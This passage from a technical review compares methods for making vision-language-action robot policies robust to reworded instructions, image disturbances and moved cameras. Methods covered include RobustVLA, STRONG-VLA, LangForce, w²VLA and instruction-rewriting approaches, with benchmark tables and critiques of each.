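Carefully choosing which input changes to train on seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 on randomly chosen changes, without the rest of their method, its success rate averaged 61.8%, slightly worse than with no extra training. With the full method except the bandit, the algorithm that chooses the changes, it reached 69.3%. The policy improved most on the kinds of change it had trained on. It gained less than four points on pushes to the arm, which were not part of training.

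The rotation result is also weak evidence about the effects of moving the camera. Rotating a flat image tilts everything in it by the same angle, whereas moving the camera changes the side from which objects are seen and their distance from the camera.

On a real FR5 arm, the researchers fine-tuned each policy on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Every policy then succeeded in all trials without disturbances. The researchers also disturbed the lighting, motor commands, images and spoken instructions, running ten trials per task for each type of disturbance. Under these disturbances, RobustVLA beat the best alternative by 65.6 points. The researchers collected more data for one task, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 100. On that task, π0's success rate under disturbance rose from 37.5% to 65.0%, while RobustVLA's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. More demonstrations are therefore a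 partial remedy, but collecting them is laborious. RobustVLA instead needs more memory and training time, but once trained it runs as fast as π0.

### Disturbed data first, clean data second

Training a policy on clean and disturbed input together creates a conflict, because the policy should respond to small details in clean images but ignore small differences in disturbed ones. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore train on the two kinds of input separately. They start with disturbed instructions, then use disturbed images, gradually strengthening the disturbances in both stages, and finish with clean data to restore precision.

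They also trained OpenVLA on a mixture of clean and disturbed data in one stage. The table compares average success rates, with separate figures for the kinds of change used in training and those held back for testing.

| Training | Text, trained | Text, held back | Image, trained | Image, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Mixed, one stage | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
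| STRONG-VLA | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on disturbed data. Doing that training in separate stages adds about three points on text and one or less on images. With or without the stages, training did not help with the image changes held back for testing, so this is a remedy for disturbances that an engineer has anticipated. Success on clean input changed by three points or less in all three models that Xie and colleagues trained.

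Many of the text disturbances are strings of meaningless characters or commands inserted to mislead the robot, so the large gains on text don't measure tolerance of ordinary paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT, which failed almost every time LIBERO-MOR added a clause to an instruction, also succeeded only about 2% of the time in these tests when the instruction included a description of an irrelevant object or of the background. It succeeded 93.0% of the time with gibberish added to the end, so extra text alone doesn't break the model or the software that prepares its input. STRONG-VLA raised OpenVLA-OFT's two low scores to 63.5% and 70.0%, although training had not included such descriptions. π0 started just as low and reached only 23.3% and 18.0%.

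Xie and colleagues report better results than RobustVLA on most of the five changes they compared. RobustVLA did better with image noise, scoring 93.8% against 81.3% on π0 and 60.9% against 1.0% on OpenVLA. Xie and colleagues' figures for π0 with RobustVLA match those in Guo and colleagues' table to the decimal, so they probably come from that table rather than a new run. Small differences between the two groups' tests could then explain some of the gap between the two methods.

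In a test on a real AIRBOT arm, STRONG-VLA helped greatly against meaningless text on one task but little on another. When the task was putting a carrot in a bowl, the text reduced the original model from ten successes in ten attempts to none, while STRONG-VLA succeeded in all ten. When the task was putting a cube on a plate, the same text reduced the original model from eight successes to one, and STRONG-VLA succeeded twice. With clean input on the cube task, STRONG-VLA succeeded six times and the original model eight, a difference too small to interpret.

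### An objective that rewards listening

A policy trained on paraphrases can learn that two sentences call for the same movement and still ignore both. LangForce, by Lian and colleagues, uses a training objective intended to make the policy rely on the instruction.

The method starts from two policies. One, $\pi(a\mid o,i)$, predicts the action $a$ from the picture $o$ and the instruction $i$. The other, $p(a\mid o)$, has only the picture. Bayes' rule connects them:

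$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,i)}{p(a\mid o)}=\log p(i\mid a,o)-\log p(i\mid o)$$

The left side measures how much more likely the action becomes when the policy receives the instruction. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the picture and the action together than from the picture alone.

In the earlier example of a kitchen with ten equally likely tasks, a movement that the robot would make only for the carrot task raises the probability of the carrot instruction from 0.1 to 1, a difference of 3.32 bits. If the arm makes the same movement under all ten instructions, the difference is zero. Increasing this difference should therefore favour actions that depend on the instruction.

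In a kitchen with only one task, the difference is zero whatever the policy does, so even in theory the objective can't reward the policy for using the instruction.

To estimate both policies with one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the VLM's input. Only the activations of these tokens reach the action network. Each token in the VLM can draw only on tokens that come before it, so the order of the input controls what the queries contain:

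- In the order picture, queries, instruction, the queries have access only to the picture.
- In the order picture, instruction, queries, they have access to both.

Training runs both orders and minimises

$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\mathcal L_{\text{both}}+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{picture}}-\beta\bigl[\log p(i\mid o,q)-\log p(i\mid o)\bigr]$$

with $\lambda=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$. $\mathcal L_{\text{both}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{picture}}$ are the errors in the predicted actions under the two orders, and $q$ stands for the activations of the queries that had only the picture. The bracket replaces the right side of the previous equation, with $q$ in place of the action.

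This replacement is questionable because $q$ is computed from the picture alone, so it contains no evidence about the instruction beyond what is in the picture. Lian and colleagues also prevent training from changing the last term, since the model could otherwise raise its score by becoming worse at language. The term therefore has no effect on what the network learns. In practice, the bracket rewards the VLM for predicting the instruction from the picture and the queries. This may well help, perhaps by preserving the VLM's language ability during fine-tuning, but it isn't the theoretical objective.

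On SIMPLER's four WidowX tasks, LangForce raised the base model's average success from 55.2% to 66.5%, with gains of 13.6 points on putting a carrot on a plate and 15.0 on putting an eggplant in a basket. This shows that the policy copes better with a simulator that looks unlike its training data. Because these are the benchmark's usual tasks, the result does not show whether the policy would reach for the spoon if the instruction were changed to ask for it. Training has to process each example in two orders, but only one is needed at run time, so the robot is no slower.

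Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual guidance, which makes a similar comparison while the robot is running. It computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then amplifies the difference the instruction makes. This takes extra computation at every step, and it can only strengthen an influence the instruction already has. If a policy reaches for the soup whatever the instruction is, the two movements are identical and there is no difference to amplify.

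Engineers can also train a policy to stop relying on a specific shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues did this with π0, which had been choosing a bowl based on the camera angle. But they had planted that cue in the training data themselves, and with ordinary data an engineer may not know which cues to look for.

### Encoding the words without the picture

Yin and Zhang traced many of VLA-Adapter's failures on paraphrases to the way its VLM mixes the words with the picture. Their remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-binding, uses T5, a frozen pretrained language model, to turn the instruction into vectors without access to any image. The VLM still processes the picture, but its text input is always "perform the task". A new action network learns from scratch to combine T5's vectors with the scene. Training uses only the canonical instructions.

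| Model | LIBERO-Goal, before → after | LIBERO-Para, before | LIBERO-Para, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% → 98.0% | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% → 78.0% | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% → 91.0% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter while the VLM still received the real instruction raised its LIBERO-Para score by only half a point, because the action network kept using the instruction from the VLM. Giving the VLM the wrong instruction cut success to 5.1%, whereas giving T5 the wrong one left it at 44.0%. A larger gain therefore depends on withholding the real instruction from the VLM as well as adding T5.

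In π0.5, whose VLM handles paraphrases well, Yin and Zhang kept the real instruction and added T5 as a supplement. T5 had little influence there. Giving it a wrong instruction lowered the score by only 1.6 points, so some of the two-point gain may come from retraining the action network. Retraining also lowered success on the canonical instructions at first, but success rose to 96.0% when the researchers retrained for twice as long.

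They then built ParaVLA, a small model that combines words and images only in the action network. It scored 91% on ten hand-written paraphrases and 92% on the original instructions, which they call near-perfect robustness. But it scored only 72.5% on LIBERO-Para's harder rewordings, about 20 points below its score on the original instructions. When they replaced T5 with the language part of a VLM, success on the ten paraphrases fell to 41%, which supports their case for T5. A larger image encoder didn't bring the improvement that larger VLMs usually bring.

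The real-robot pilot provides little evidence. The original VLA-Adapter failed every trial, even with the canonical instructions, so paraphrasing could not lower its success rate. The modified version succeeded in 50% of trials with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases.

### A planner for the words and a policy for the movement

An engineer can also keep free-form instructions from reaching the policy. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) does this with a policy called w²VLA, short for "where-what". A general-purpose VLM acts as the planner. It receives the request, a picture and a list of the robot's learned skills, and returns a series of short commands. It turns "Produce goes on the blue plate" into "pick up, banana", "place into, blue plate" and so on for each item.

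A frozen image-text model then scores how well each patch of the camera image matches the object's name, producing a heatmap that shows where the object is. The policy first uses the heatmap to decide where to act, then uses the skill's name to decide what to do there. During training, the ordinary image features are hidden half the time, which makes it harder for the policy to guess the skill from the object's appearance.

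In real-robot tests, this separation made the policy follow new combinations of words. Each of four scenarios had two objects, each paired with one skill in 16 demonstrations, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. The researchers then swapped the skills between the objects and scored each attempt on whether the robot chose the right object, used the right skill and finished the task. The three policies tested all scored 94% to 96% on the original pairs. On the swapped pairs, w²VLA scored 91.7%, π0.5 scored 38.2%, and OTTER, a policy with a similar frozen image-text model, scored 30.6%. π0.5 and OTTER usually went to the right object but repeated the skill they had learned with it.

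Tsagkas and colleagues then trained one w²VLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | Unaltered | Reworded instruction | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.5% | 72.0% |
| w²VLA | 88.6% | 88.6% | 9.8% |
| OTTER | 77.2% | 20.6% | 49.1% |

#### The price in viewpoint

w²VLA lost nothing when the instruction was reworded because the policy received the same command as before. Tsagkas and colleagues point out that this reflects the interface and not the policy's own grasp of language. The difficulty of understanding free speech has moved to the planner, and the score assumes that the planner gets every rewording right. If it turned "cooktop" into the wrong object, the policy would carry out the wrong command perfectly.

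The policy's performance collapses when the camera moves because the heatmap marks a place in the picture, and the policy learned which movement goes with each place from only one camera position. OTTER uses the same frozen image features without the heatmap, and it kept well over half of its success rate when the camera moved.

The heatmaps in these simulated tests were also unrealistically good. LIBERO's objects look so unlike their names that the real heatmap never peaked on the target in 3,775 steps on LIBERO-Object. Tsagkas and colleagues therefore used the simulator's exact object outlines, and they call the results an upper bound. Even with a perfect outline of the object, the policy failed when the camera was moved.

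Robustness to wording and to viewpoint don't have to conflict. π0.5 succeeds somewhat less often when either changes, but its performance doesn't collapse. They conflict in w²VLA because it describes locations on the flat grid of the image. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth and camera calibration to convert the heatmap into positions relative to the robot's base, which would stay the same wherever the camera stood. Lyu and colleagues' method of redrawing the picture from the old viewpoint might serve the same purpose. Until someone tests such a combination, w²VLA would suit a robot in a workshop with a fixed camera and many speakers better than one that moves around a home.

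### Rewriting the request once

Watts and Cui change the instruction when a policy can't be retrained. They scored 5,453 combinations of task and phrase, using simulated rollouts where possible and errors in the gripper commands otherwise. A language model then condensed the results into ten to twenty rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish" and changing "onto" to "on".

When a person makes a request, one model writes out its reasoning about the scene and the request, which takes about 2.5 seconds. Another model rewrites the request according to the rules, which takes one or two seconds with a small local model and 10 to 17 seconds with the larger commercial models. The policy then uses the new wording for the whole rollout.

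On 12 SIMPLER tasks not used to write the rules, the best type of rulebook raised π0's success rate by 16% to 27% in relative terms. The starting rates were low, so this is a gain of 4 to 6.5 percentage points. The table shows results with Claude as the rewriter, and its last column gives the relative gain over a rewriter with only one generic rule.

| Source of the request | Before | After | Relative gain over generic rewriting |
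|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.0% | about 28% | 11.2% |
| Natural rewordings by a VLM | 26.0% | about 31% | 4.7% |
| Convoluted rewordings by a VLM | 24.5% | about 31% | 26.6% |

Canonical instructions gave 36.1%, so the rules recovered a little over a third of the loss on people's requests. Generic rewriting alone recovered nearly half of that amount. On convoluted requests, generic rewriting recovered nothing, so the whole gain came from the learned rules.

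On LIBERO, similar rules raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks it had been fine-tuned on and made no difference on the others. Replacing "hot plate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on about nine of the 200 test phrases. If all nine were among the 100 phrases from the fine-tuned tasks, this substitution alone would account for about four of the 4.2 points gained there. The method may therefore work largely by finding and replacing a few very harmful words.

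A fixed rule can't correct every swing in performance, such as the conflicting effects of naming the eggplant's colour. The rules are also specific to one policy, so a new policy would need its own set of scored phrases. A substitution could be wrong in a new scene, such as a kitchen with both a stove and a separate hot plate. Watts and Cui tested the method only in simulation.

### Checking candidates at every step

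CoVer also leaves the policy unchanged, but it works at every step of the rollout. It considers eight rewordings of the instruction, with five possible actions for each. A separately trained verifier model scores the 40 pairs and picks the best. The title of CoVer's 2026 ECCV paper claims that scaling verification can be more effective than scaling policy learning.

Watts and Cui got the opposite result on their 12 tasks.

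| Instructions | π0 alone | π0 with CoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| Natural rewordings | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| Convoluted rewordings | 24.5% | 21.6% |

Watts and Cui took some care to make the comparison fair. With the verifier switched off, their copy of CoVer reproduced its published baseline. Their conclusion also held when they used the CoVer developers' rule, which counts a rollout as successful if it reaches the goal at any moment. But they were comparing CoVer with their own method, and they had built at least eight of the 12 tasks. The verifier may be less reliable on those tasks, which an independent test on both sets of tasks could show. Either way, CoVer has to score its candidates at every step, while rewriting happens once.

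BYOVLA, the method RobustVLA's headline gains are measured against, uses large external models to find parts of the camera image that influence the policy but don't matter for the task, and paints over them. In Guo and colleagues' tests on π0, it gained 22.3 points with dead pixels but lost 7.5 when the colours changed, for an average gain of 4.0 over six kinds of image change. It didn't help with changed instructions or motor commands. A rollout took roughly nine minutes, about 50 times as long as the 11 seconds with RobustVLA.

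None of these methods can supply a detail that the person left out. If a kitchen has two bowls and the request is for "the bowl", every rewording is equally vague, and the robot would have to ask which one. KnowNo, the planner from Wu, Xian and colleagues' first tests, asks in such cases, but asking works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. A design like w²VLA makes this easier for skills, because software can reject any command that isn't on the list, before the arm moves. However, a wrong object name passes that check, and the policy searches for the wrong object.
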